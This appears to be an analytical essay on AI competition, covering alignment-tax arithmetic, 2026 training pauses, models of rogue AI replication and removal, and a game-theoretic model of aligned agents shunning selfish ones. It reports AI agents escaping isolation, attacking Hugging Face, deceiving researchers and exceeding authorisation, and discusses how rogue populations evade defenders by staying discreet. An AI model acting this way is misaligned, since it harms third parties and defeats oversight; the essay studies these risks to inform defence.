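Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent competition from determining the future: a world government, strong cooperation among separate powers, or defences good enough for each community to ignore its competitors. If humans will not choose the future without at least one of these, the chance that they don't choose it is at least the chance that all three are absent. Someone who gave the first condition a 50% chance, the second 50% if the first failed, and the third 50% if both failed would have to accept at least a one-in-eight chance that humans don't choose the future. Those who don't want to rely on defence have to restrict competition through a world government or strong cooperation.

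Carlsmith's examples of possible restrictions include bans on creating agents with locust-like values, and limits on space settlement, reproduction, technological progress and military power. For the company and its rival, such rules might forbid building an AI that pursues growth for its own sake, or cap how quickly any population of AIs could expand. The rules would have to bind the rival too, because if only the company accepted a limit on growth, it would fall behind faster than before.

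A narrow ban would be less intrusive. One member of the audience suggested allowing all values except the locusts', since agreements can handle most other conflicts. Carlsmith replied that this would help if only a few kinds of value were dangerous, but that people would first have to check each of the other handicaps. Another questioner pointed out that the first locusts will be only partly locust-like. Regulators would therefore have to decide how much ambition is too much, and then detect it in AIs that might have good reasons to hide it. Limits on computing power or spacecraft would be easier to check, but they would also restrict harmless agents.

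### Could the restrictions last?

Even a singleton would have to deal with conflicts among its own members, unexpected events and gradual changes in its values. Selection also happens at many levels, including among firms and ideas, and Carlsmith wonders what it would even mean to shut all of it down. The restrictions would have to stop dangerous kinds of change without stopping people from learning and changing their minds.

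AI could make lasting enforcement more practical than ever. Assadi describes a civilisation in which AI systems make the most important decisions and enforce the laws. These systems could keep their goals unchanged, so the civilisation could keep its values long after its founders had died. But Assadi warns that trying to prevent competition from eroding people's values may not work and may increase other risks.

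One such risk is tyranny. A system that can find and stop every forbidden AI can probably find and stop political opponents too, and rulers whose enforcers never age or change sides could be very hard to remove. Carlsmith compares the remedy to the Greek myth in which Cronus eats his children because of a prophecy that they will overthrow him. He points out that people tend to imagine their favourite version of central control and then get a different one, which might be totalitarian or simply incompetent.

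Stagnation is a danger even under well-meaning rulers. Guilds and monopolies protect themselves by keeping newcomers out, and a world order set up to limit competition might keep out new ideas in the same way. If it had settled on the wrong values, there might be nobody left outside it to show that another way of life was better. Such an order could also be weak against outsiders. When an audience member asked what would happen if a civilisation that had restrained itself met aliens that hadn't, Carlsmith accepted that it would lose or have to join an arms race, though he thinks life is probably so rare that no aliens are close enough to meet.

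He nevertheless concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of restriction, at least on locust-like values. His conclusion assumes that unlimited competition would destroy much of what matters, and that people can restrict it without creating something equally bad. Both assumptions are uncertain. Shulman's argument and the case for strong defences weaken the first, but neither deals with competition on Earth, where rivals share one planet and people are easy to kill.

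Some restrictions would be easier to reverse. *How to make the future better*, another Forethought essay, suggests delaying large-scale settlement of space and use of its resources to keep options open. Without such a delay, a country or company with a temporary lead in technology might outgrow everyone else without fighting, by capturing energy within the solar system, perhaps a billion times what the Earth receives from the Sun. A delay would still need enforcement, but inspectors could watch launch sites on Earth, since by Hanson's reasoning probes are easiest to stop before they leave.

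## What alignment costs in speed and capability

The handicaps Carlsmith describes come from what good agents value. Even without these handicaps, aligned AIs can fall behind because of the alignment tax, the speed or capability lost in aligning them. How large a tax they can bear depends on how far ahead they are and how long they need to stay ahead.

### How a tax uses up a lead

Suppose the company's best AI is L months ahead, meaning that the rival would need L months at its current speed to match it. Suppose also that work on alignment makes the company progress more slowly than the rival by a fraction c. Each month, the rival makes one month's progress and the company makes 1 − c, so the lead shrinks by c months. The rival catches up after

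L/c

months. With a tax of 10%, a four-month lead lasts 40 months. With a tax of 5% it lasts 80 months, and with 20% it lasts 20.

A single pause shortens a company's lead by the length of the pause. If a company with a four-month lead pauses for two weeks, it has three and a half months left, which would last 35 months at a tax of 10%. Regular pauses amount to a permanent tax. A company that stopped for two weeks every six months would lose about 8% of its time, so a four-month lead would last about four years.

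Safety training may instead lower the capability of each model without slowing progress from one model to the next. If models gain two points a month on some test and safety training removes three points, the company loses a month and a half of its lead. The lead shrinks no further unless safety training removes more points from each new model. Most studies compare a single model before and after safety training, so they measure this kind of loss rather than c.

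The formula also assumes that the rival keeps progressing at the same speed. A rival that progresses by copying the company's published methods will slow down as it runs out of things to copy. A rival that catches up in capability still has only 1% of the resources, although it can use them as well as the company can.

### Capability lost and gained in safety training

Researchers usually define the alignment tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, so the tax is negative if the score rises. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses this definition.

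In 2021, Askell and colleagues were the first to study the idea that alignment can make AI systems slower or less capable, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Lin and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because today's leading systems are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

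*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured a much larger loss in reasoning models. The researchers trained copies of s1.1-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one set of examples, called SafeChain, the model reasons at length before it responds, while in the other, DirectRefusal, it thinks briefly in a fixed form of words and refuses. The researchers then tested the copies on competition mathematics, other mathematics problems and PhD-level science questions, and counted how often the copies gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

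| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain as well | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal instead | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The safest version lost 31 points and ended up worse at reasoning than the model had been before it was trained to reason. Two other models also lost about 15 points each on the science questions after DirectRefusal. SafeChain's effects varied more. One model, built with DeepSeek's reasoning data, lost only one point but still gave harmful answers 42% of the time, down from 51%. Another, LIMO, lost eight points without becoming any safer, so its loss is better evidence of poor training than of a trade-off.

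Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But their method was crude compared with what a large developer can do. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight chips, and it may have taught the model to stop reasoning as well as to refuse.

More recent methods have produced much smaller losses. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests building alignment in during the first and longest stage of training, using text about how AI systems behave. Average scores fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Factual knowledge and the ability to follow instructions hardly changed, but some models did worse on everyday physical reasoning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* describes how to restrict safety training to changes that should leave general performance roughly intact. *SAVeR²* (2026) selects training examples of moderate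 difficulty for the same purpose.

Safety training improved models on some tests. In *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), four small models (2 to 8 billion parameters) each gained 9 to 14 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On four other tests of knowledge and reasoning, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 3, and each model's average change was between −1.4 and +0.3. The large gains on TruthfulQA make the models more useful to anyone who wants accurate answers. They may not help a model gain resources, though, since truthfulness is partly what alignment is supposed to produce.

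Reviewers of this research disagree about whether the tax is inevitable. The survey of trustworthiness defines it as an inevitable result of safety training, and notes that even methods that reduce it leave a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. The recent results favour measuring both, because the size of the tax varies so much with the method, and sometimes there is a gain instead of a loss.

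None of these studies shows how much speed or capability a developer would lose by aligning a powerful agent. Many test whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is easier to train and measure than loyalty through weeks of unsupervised work. Evidence about such agents comes mostly from their developers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as both more capable and better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some tasks legitimately. Capability and alignment can therefore improve together from one model to the next. But these results don't show whether alignment reduced Astra's speed or capability, because nobody has published scores for a version trained without it.

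### What the 2026 pauses took from developers

Developers also have to contain and monitor their models. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and further safety work had delayed Astra's release by "a certain number of weeks".

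Some alignment measures permanently reduce the computing power available for other work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If a developer's computing power tripled every year, a 20% overhead on everything it ran would set it back by about two months. That would erase half of a four-month lead, but the setback wouldn't grow as long as the overhead stayed at 20%.

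Anthropic, a competing developer, also slowed down after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. By the start of September, most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, but some of the riskiest environments remained closed.

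OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company resumed training its most capable models on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

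The two pauses add up to 25 days. If OpenAI lost that much time every year, or about 7% of its time, a four-month lead would last nearly five years. But both pauses fell within about eleven weeks of the July attack. If OpenAI continued to pause at that rate, it would lose almost a third of its time and the lead would last only about 13 months. The real loss could be smaller, because some work continued during the pauses, or larger, because the biggest run waited longer.

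In late September, OpenAI also abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests and tried to deceive researchers, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026). Customers therefore waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for an improved Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out.

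It is debatable whether all of this counts as an alignment tax. OpenAI lost the time because its agents did things it didn't want, and a developer that had solved alignment wouldn't have needed to pause. A reckless company would also suffer if its agents attacked other firms or ignored its customers. But a rival AI that served only itself would have no reason to pause over such behaviour, so it would gain on OpenAI by the full length of every pause.

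### Why the open-weight lag is a different quantity

A four-month lead is realistic in the competition between closed and open-weight AI models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas a closed model stays on its developer's computers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On the index used for the estimate, which combines many tests of capability, the average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

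Other measurements suggest a longer lag. According to Interconnects, the lag has varied between about three and seven months since early 2025, though the tests run models with simpler tools than people use in practice. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag may be almost twice what public tests show. In cyberattack and defence skills, it was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

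The lag gives some idea of how far behind a criminal group would be if it removed the safeguards from the best model it could download. A group that stole the newest closed model would have no lag. The lag doesn't measure the distance between aligned and unaligned systems, because developers train both open and closed models to be safe. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba have released both kinds. Researchers at Huawei compared 32 models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), and two of the three that best resisted harmful requests were open-weight models from OpenAI. Closed models can be badly aligned, as GPT-6.1 Astra was.

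Much of the lag probably comes from differences in resources. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, OpenAI used about eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as the Chinese company Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model released five months later.

The lag also doesn't directly measure c, which depends on how the gap changes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. If safety work was slowing the closed developers then, something else more than offset it. These figures predate the summer's pauses, however.

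### Does competition make developers drop safeguards?

Hendrycks predicts that developers will stop investing in safety if their competitors don't invest in it. The clearest recent test came in February 2026, when Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The company dropped a commitment from the original 2023 policy to stop training or releasing more powerful models if its safeguards weren't adequate.

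Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The new version therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay highly capable models in some circumstances. In one of these, the promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all relevant competitors have good safeguards, Anthropic will delay as needed to match those safeguards.

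Under the catch-up formula, a developer that is four months ahead can delay for up to four months without being overtaken, but any delay would put a developer that is level with its competitors behind. The rule could therefore fail when a race is closest. If two developers with such policies each believed that they had no significant lead, and neither trusted the other's safeguards, the policies might not require either of them to wait.

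Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons for the change besides competition. It says that it had met its existing safety standard at reasonable cost, but that it might be impossible for one company to meet the higher standards alone. It cites a report that rates protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had become dangerous enough to trigger stricter rules, which made it hard to persuade governments to act.

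The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place. The revision is therefore good evidence that competition can make a developer withdraw a promise to accept large future losses, but weaker evidence that competition makes developers remove existing safeguards.

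Later events also complicate Hendrycks's prediction. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought best, and in the summer it paused some training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that slowing down could put OpenAI behind Anthropic's release schedule while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, but OpenAI slowed down anyway. Both companies acted only after their agents had caused serious incidents, and both soon resumed most of their work, so these pauses test the prediction less than longer ones would.

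### Can customers or the law reverse the incentive?

Customers sometimes reward alignment. OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or telling users what it had done. Businesses also have reasons to want agents that do both. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely for business customers, so improving these behaviours could help a developer grow, which would make this part of the alignment tax negative.

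Customers have less reason to pay for other safeguards. They can't easily see how securely a developer trains its unreleased models, and an attack by those models may harm people who aren't its customers. Safeguards can also get in customers' way. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitoring would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and a user whose task keeps stopping may switch to a less cautious competitor.

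A law can help by slowing competitors equally. If safety rules slow both the company and its rival by 10%, c is zero and the company keeps its lead. Current laws do only a little of this. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Publishing a plan takes little time compared with pausing training, and a developer that commits to less in its plan may still move faster.

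Anthropic recommends that independent bodies decide whether each leading developer has made an adequate case for the safety of its systems. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards so that they don't compete by lowering them. Such rules could remove much of the advantage of being careless, but only among developers they can be enforced against. If a law slowed every careful developer by 10%, one with a four-month lead over a criminal group, or over a government that refused to take part, would still lose that lead in 40 months, just as if it had slowed down alone.

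## Whether rival AIs can gain a foothold and be removed

A company with a few months' lead over a criminal group could use its better AI to find and disable the group's AI. Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, expects good AIs to defeat bad ones in this way. If he is right, the occasional rival that escapes the law will be removed before it has much effect.

### "My good AI against your bad AI"

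In January 2024, a TIME interviewer asked LeCun what would happen if someone with an urge to dominate built that goal into an AI. LeCun answered, "it's my good AI against your bad AI". He expected smarter, well-behaved AIs to take down the bad ones, much as police forces and armies deal with dangerous people.

LeCun gave his reasons at greater length that year in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He argued that AI advances in small steps, and that each step spreads so fast that nobody gets far ahead. Other developers reproduced AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, within three months. He also argued that some of the many groups building AI will make safe, controllable systems that people can use against any that go rogue. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that screens what reaches them. A foreign propaganda system would then have to get past millions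 of assistants at least as capable as itself, just as a spammer has to get past spam filters.

LeCun told TIME that developers should release powerful models openly, so that the good side progresses as fast as possible and "the bad guys always trail behind". His own point that discoveries spread quickly counts against this. If anyone can reproduce a breakthrough in three months, the bad guys trail by only three months, and an open release shortens that lag to the time it takes to download the model. The good side's advantage then has to come from having more AIs and more money, as in the 99-to-1 case.

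The spam comparison fits rival AIs that have to approach their victims, because a filter checks every message before the recipient reads it. Nobody checks every program on every rented server, so a rogue AI that only tries to earn money and copy itself faces fewer defences.

TIME's interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would lose if anyone could download a powerful AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere, yet the police still have a legal monopoly on force. That is a fair answer if rogue AIs resemble armed criminals, whom the police keep in check without eliminating them, but it is less reassuring if one rogue AI could do irreparable damage, for example with an engineered disease. LeCun cited research that found no such danger from the AI models of the time, but he accepted that future systems are "a different story".

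### What attackers can do and defenders can't

In reply to this kind of optimism, otto.barten and Martin argue in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025) that LeCun's good AI may not be allowed to stop the bad one. Steven Byrnes addressed the same problem in his 2022 essay, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*. Seth Herd, commenting on the 2025 essay, recommends Byrnes's for its treatment of nuclear weapons, which Herd considers the biggest danger.

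A defender has to secure every weak point, because an attacker needs only one. Layers of defence help if the attacker has to get through all of them. If each of three layers stops 90% of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets through. But suppose an AI could take over by succeeding in any one of three areas, such as hacking, biology or control of weapons. If the defences in each area are 90% reliable, an AI that tries all three has a 27% chance of success.

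This arithmetic applies to a single decisive attack. It reverses for a rogue AI that is trying to grow, because the AI has to stay hidden every month while defenders need to find it only once. If they have a 10% chance of finding it each month, it has a 28% chance of staying hidden for a year. So the attacker has a larger advantage in a sudden attack than in a long campaign to gain resources. otto.barten and Martin think a sudden attack is plausible even from an AI too weak to be confident of winning. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months may prefer a small chance of success to none.

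Defenders also have to obey the law. A rogue AI can run on hacked servers and hire people with stolen money, whereas a defensive AI acts for people whom a court could punish. otto.barten and Martin consider the forms a defensive AI might take. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but has few rights outside them. Police can act only against a crime, and only within their own country. An army or a secret service can act abroad, but doing so could start a war. An AI that took over the functions of government would have the widest powers, but the public might not accept it.

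The rogue AI's owner may not cooperate either. A company that had lost control of its AI would probably welcome help, but an owner who wanted the AI to take over, or who didn't think it was dangerous, would refuse. The defenders would need legal grounds to act, and they might have none if the AI was gaining power through persuasion alone. Governments could pass laws that give defenders more freedom to act, but otto.barten and Martin warn that these laws might threaten citizens.

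These limits matter less against AIs that break the law to survive, because hacking and fraud give the police grounds to act in most countries. A company can also close a rogue AI's account with it without anyone's permission. Defenders have other advantages, such as money, staff, public trust and help from the authorities, which otto.barten and Martin acknowledge, though they conclude that the balance is uncertain. Herd thinks defences could make the world safer for months or years against AI of roughly human ability, but wouldn't hold against one far better than people at strategy and invention.

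### When a rival population grows

Defenders can stop a rival AI population from growing without removing every copy. The population grows only if it gains copies faster than it loses them, so defenders can also stop its growth by making new copies harder to get.

Suppose that each instance (running copy) of a rogue AI earns e dollars a month and spends it all on computing power, which costs c dollars a month per instance. Its income pays for e/c instances in the following month, including itself. If defenders shut down a fraction r of instances each month, the population grows only if

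(e/c) × (1 − r) > 1

The table gives some invented examples, each starting with 1,000 instances.

| Monthly income per instance | Monthly computing cost per instance | Share shut down each month | Instances after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $400 | 0% | 14,600 |
| $500 | $400 | 10% | 4,100 |
| $500 | $400 | 30% | 200 |
| $500 | $480 | 10% | 460 |
| $400 | $400 | 10% | 280 |

When each AI instance earns $500 and its computing costs $400, the population shrinks only if defenders shut down more than 20% of it each month. If they can shut down only 10%, they can still shrink the population without finding more instances, by raising the price of computing power by a fifth or cutting the AIs' income by a fifth.

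In *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional forecast that branches off from the *AI 2027* scenario, governments make cloud companies check their customers' identities, and many countries make it a crime to pay a rogue AI. These measures help, but many of the AIs get round them by hacking, or by paying, deceiving or threatening people to get their help.

A rogue AI that steals computing power doesn't have to pay for it, so its growth depends on how many machines it can break into and how fast people clean them up. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) uses the example of the Morris worm, a small program that a graduate student released in November 1988. Within a day, it copied itself to about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. Starting from one machine, it would have doubled about every two hours. Some institutions disconnected themselves for days.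 The worm needed no intelligence to spread, but it could run on ordinary computers, whereas far fewer machines could run a large AI model.

Growth also slows as a population gets bigger, because the easiest victims and best-paid work go first. Suppose in the example that income starts at $500 and falls by $1 for every thousand instances. If defenders shut down 10% a month, growth stops at about 56,000 instances. At 15% it stops at about 29,000, and at 20% it never starts. Removal that is too slow to eliminate the population can therefore still keep it small.

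Whether a small population survives depends heavily on luck. If instances copy themselves two and a half times as often as defenders shut them down, a population that starts with one instance still has a 40% chance of dying out. If it starts with five, the chance is 1%. But this assumes defenders find each instance separately, and five that share a payment account might all be shut down together.

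A population of AIs that can't sustain itself may still persist if people want it to exist and keep adding to it. For example, if a population would otherwise shrink by a fifth each month, but people release 1,000 new instances each month, it would settle at 5,000.

The population in the second row of the table grows by 12.5% a month, so even with a foothold it would lose share to favoured AIs that grew by 15%.

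### Copying a model or copying its ideas

These examples assume that a rogue AI copies its weights. A copy has to run on powerful hardware, which is expensive and conspicuous for the largest models. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, a cloud company becomes suspicious when several accounts pay in cryptocurrency for work that needs unusually large amounts of memory. But the AI's developer can't switch off a copy that runs on someone else's machines.

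Defence then depends on what the owners of those machines do. The cloud company in the scenario doesn't report its discovery, because the authorities would probably confiscate the equipment without paying for it. Instead, someone there copies the weights and sells access to them. Within a month, anyone with enough computing power can run the AI.

Other populations may spread only through text, such as prompts, notes and memory files, while whoever runs the converted agents keeps paying for the computing power. Income and computing costs then hardly matter. The population grows if each converted agent converts more than one other, on average, before someone resets it. For example, if 60% of readers adopt an agent's notes, the population grows when each agent's notes reach two others (1.2 conversions per agent) but dies out when they reach an average of only 1.5 (0.9 conversions per agent).

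Chassang compares the spread of text between AI agents to bacteria exchanging plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance from one species to another. Text can likewise pass between agents that share no ancestry, including agents from different companies, so a developer who restricts one model may fail to stop an idea that also works on others.

However, a population of this kind is very vulnerable while it runs on a developer's own computers, because the developer can stop every agent at once, delete the notes and start again. The developer can't do this to copies run elsewhere from stolen weights. Even after a reset, one forgotten file could restart the process.

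### What AI agents have done so far

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on tasks they would need to perform to replicate. In controlled settings, the success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. This is good evidence that entry is becoming easier, but weaker evidence that a population could survive, because a copy in the real world also has to cover its own costs and avoid people who are looking for it. A high score on separate tasks can also overstate the ability to do them all. If replication took four steps with a 60% chance of success at each, an AI that couldn't retry would complete all four only 13% of the time.

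The most serious real incident to date is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026), OpenAI had relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the ExploitGym hacking test and relied on an isolated environment to keep the models off the internet, but the isolation failed.

An August investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents apparently focused more on how their test was scored than on earning money or surviving outside OpenAI, so the attack is poor evidence of how well agents could do either.

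It is better evidence of how ideas spread. About ten hours after one agent had set up the board, a new agent with the same task found it and took over the first agent's research. The new agent then decided to delegate work and was soon directing hundreds of others. Chassang interprets this as the spread of memes, the biologist Richard Dawkins's term for ideas that people copy from one another roughly as living things copy genes. Success and access to the board helped some agents win others over, although none needed to make a full copy of itself.

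The agents' written reasoning supports this interpretation. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it". Another saw the same kind of activity on the board, called it "clearly unethical" and refused to join. So agents given similar tasks could end up on opposite sides after reading the same board, and testing one agent alone wouldn't have revealed this.

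Chassang admits that his own model works differently, since its agents need resources to reproduce. The board is also only a partial example of selection. Agents passed on ideas and some ideas attracted followers, but the board doesn't show that the ideas kept improving or could have survived OpenAI's intervention.

The attack also complicates LeCun's prediction that bad AIs will have worse technology than good ones, because these agents ran on some of a leading developer's most advanced models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before it was clear whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. That is fast for an investigation, but a population of agents that doubled every day would grow 128-fold in that time.

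LeCun drew a different lesson from the incident, telling Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that it was "totally preventable". In his view, the agents did exactly what their developers had asked, and the isolated environments were "leaky and horribly designed". Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, also blames the developer. According to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, she wants companies to face testing requirements and liability for foreseeable harm. She was responding to Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and sees the attack as a warning about agents that cheat and deceive.

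Better isolation would probably have prevented this attack, so LeCun and Dignum have a point. But this supports keeping bad AIs out rather than relying on good AIs to defeat them later. If a leading developer can design its isolation badly, other developers probably will too, and some will have less money to spend on security.

Azhar mentions six further incidents that OpenAI identified, and a report by the UK AI Security Institute on agents' unsanctioned behaviour during hacking tests. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and that harmful software from one model had run on 15 systems. Furze adds that a government in the Asia-Pacific region lost 2,500 personnel records to a group of agents built on openly available models. These incidents show that agents can get into other people's systems,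 but none of the accounts describes agents that then paid for their own computing power and replaced the copies they lost.

### The forecast of 100,000 rogue AIs

The Rogue Replication Timeline predicted much faster progress. In its scenario, a developer creates the first AI that can copy itself and survive without human control in early 2026. About six months later, someone openly releases a model with the same ability. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others send it out deliberately with cryptocurrency and instructions to multiply. There are about 100,000 rogue instances by November 2026 and a million by about April 2027.

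The scenario divides the instances in November 2026 by what they are trying to do.

| Aim | Share |
|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% |
| Other aims, from helping people to spreading a message | 7% |
| Destruction | 3% |

Much of the rogue population starts with human help. Most of the money-makers begin with resources from people and send them part of the proceeds, and the cyberwarfare agents begin with support from governments. The scenario calls these AIs rogue because nobody can control them any longer, even if they still follow their original instructions. Furze uses "rogue" more narrowly and concludes that none of the incidents known by early September involved a rogue AI.

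On either definition, the incidents documented by early October were much smaller. The forecast for November is more than 140 times the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face, and those agents apparently still depended on OpenAI to run them. Some rogue AIs may have escaped notice, but in the scenario, governments hurriedly form teams to track the AIs within the first few months, and the public briefly panics. If a wave of that kind had begun in mid-2026, clear signs should have appeared by October.

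The forecast may have been wrong only about the date. A population that grows from 100,000 instances to a million in five months grows by about 58% a month. At that rate, if it started six months late, it would have only about 6,300 instances in November instead of 100,000. A missed date is therefore stronger evidence against the forecast's timing than against the possibility of such a population.

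The growth rate is harder to believe. To sustain growth of 58% while defenders shut down 10% of instances a month, each instance would have to earn about 1.8 times its computing cost. Companies can legally run similar models for the same kinds of work, and competition from them would push prices down towards that cost. Crime might be more profitable, but it also draws police attention. Growth this fast would probably need continued support from people, or a better model that could earn more. The scenario includes both, with rogue instances switching to a powerful stolen model in early 2027.

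The large size of that model would also limit the population. In a discussion of the scenario, its author estimated that a shortage of computing power would hold the number of rogue AIs based on it to a few million at most. The same shortage prevents the earlier rogue AIs from training better successors, so they can improve only by fine-tuning themselves or building better tools. A few million instances could do great harm, but the companies and governments hunting them would have more computing power and better models.

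### How weak defences can strengthen rivals

Even when defenders can shrink a rival population, the survivors may be harder to remove. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, defenders concentrate on the most destructive AIs, which is one reason so few rogue instances have destructive aims. The AIs that quietly earn money attract less attention and make up most of the population.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 rogue instances are conspicuous and 100 are discreet. Both kinds would grow by 25% a month if left alone, but defenders shut down 40% of the conspicuous ones each month and only 10% of the discreet ones. The total falls to about 350 after eight months. It then rises, because nearly three quarters of the remaining instances are discreet, and passes 1,000 again after about 20 months. A defender who counted only the total would notice the problem late, because the discreet instances increase even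 while the total is falling.

Chassang draws a similar lesson from medicine. Antibiotic doses too weak to stop bacteria favour resistant strains. Likewise, agents that repeatedly meet weak safeguards can learn to get round them, then pass on what they learn in files or prompts. A company that tests agents with poor security therefore endangers everyone else. Chassang suggests independent oversight of tests designed to find ways past safeguards, with stricter rules for more dangerous capabilities. After an incident, developers should contain the agents, trace every file they made or used, and put those files out of other agents' reach.

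He also suggests holding some AI in reserve, as doctors do with certain antibiotics. If developers release their best models widely and at once, rivals can study them and adapt. Models kept back for monitoring and intervention would still be unfamiliar to the agents they might have to stop. This conflicts with LeCun's advice to release powerful models as openly as possible. Open release helps more people defend themselves, but it also lets rivals practise against the same models. A reserve would be more useful for surprising an adversary than for helping ordinary users protect their own systems.

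Agents can also plan ahead and hide among others, which bacteria can't. Chassang compares them in this respect to insurgents, whom governments often find with the help of the people living around them. No central monitor can watch every exchange in a large population of agents, but other agents might notice when one starts to misbehave. He therefore wants developers to train agents not only to refuse to take part, but also to keep evidence and report it clearly. In the Hugging Face attack, about 500 agents didn't join, but the other 700 carried on. A quick warning to OpenAI's staff might have done more to stop them than a refusal did.

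## Whether aligned AIs can keep selfish ones out by refusing to deal with them

An agent that notices another misbehaving can also refuse to do business with it. Few agents can do everything for themselves, so one that nobody will trade or work with should find it hard to grow. If all aligned agents shunned selfish ones, the aligned agents might keep their share without help from people.

Chassang tests this idea in *Interactive Alignment*, published in July 2026 and revised in October. He imagines an economy where AI agents make most of the decisions, and where people write the agents' original principles but have no control afterwards. He asks which principles would keep the agents giving part of their output to people.

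### The farming game

Chassang's agents run farms. Half grow barley and half grow hops, and it takes both crops to make beer. In each round, every agent chooses what to plant and then meets a random partner who grows the other crop. Each can read the other's principles before deciding whether to trade. If either refuses, neither gets any beer.

An agent that has beer divides it between humans, who drink it, and the expansion of its own farm. Some farms then close and new ones replace them. The more an agent has invested in expansion, the more likely it is to win a new farm, which inherits its principles.

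Giving beer to humans is therefore a handicap. Suppose that 90 of 100 farms give away half their beer, the other 10 keep all of it, and everyone trades with everyone. If each farm makes one unit of beer, the generous farms invest a total of 45 units and the selfish ones invest 10. The selfish farms get 18% of the new farms, although they make up 10% of the old ones. If 40 farms close and are replaced each round, the number of selfish farms rises from 10 to about 13 after the first round.

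Chassang considers this problem harder than the problem of cooperation among people. He compares it with the model in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003), where groups that punish cheats can outdo other groups because their members cooperate more. But beer that goes to humans doesn't help the farms, so a group of generous farms grows more slowly than a group of selfish ones.

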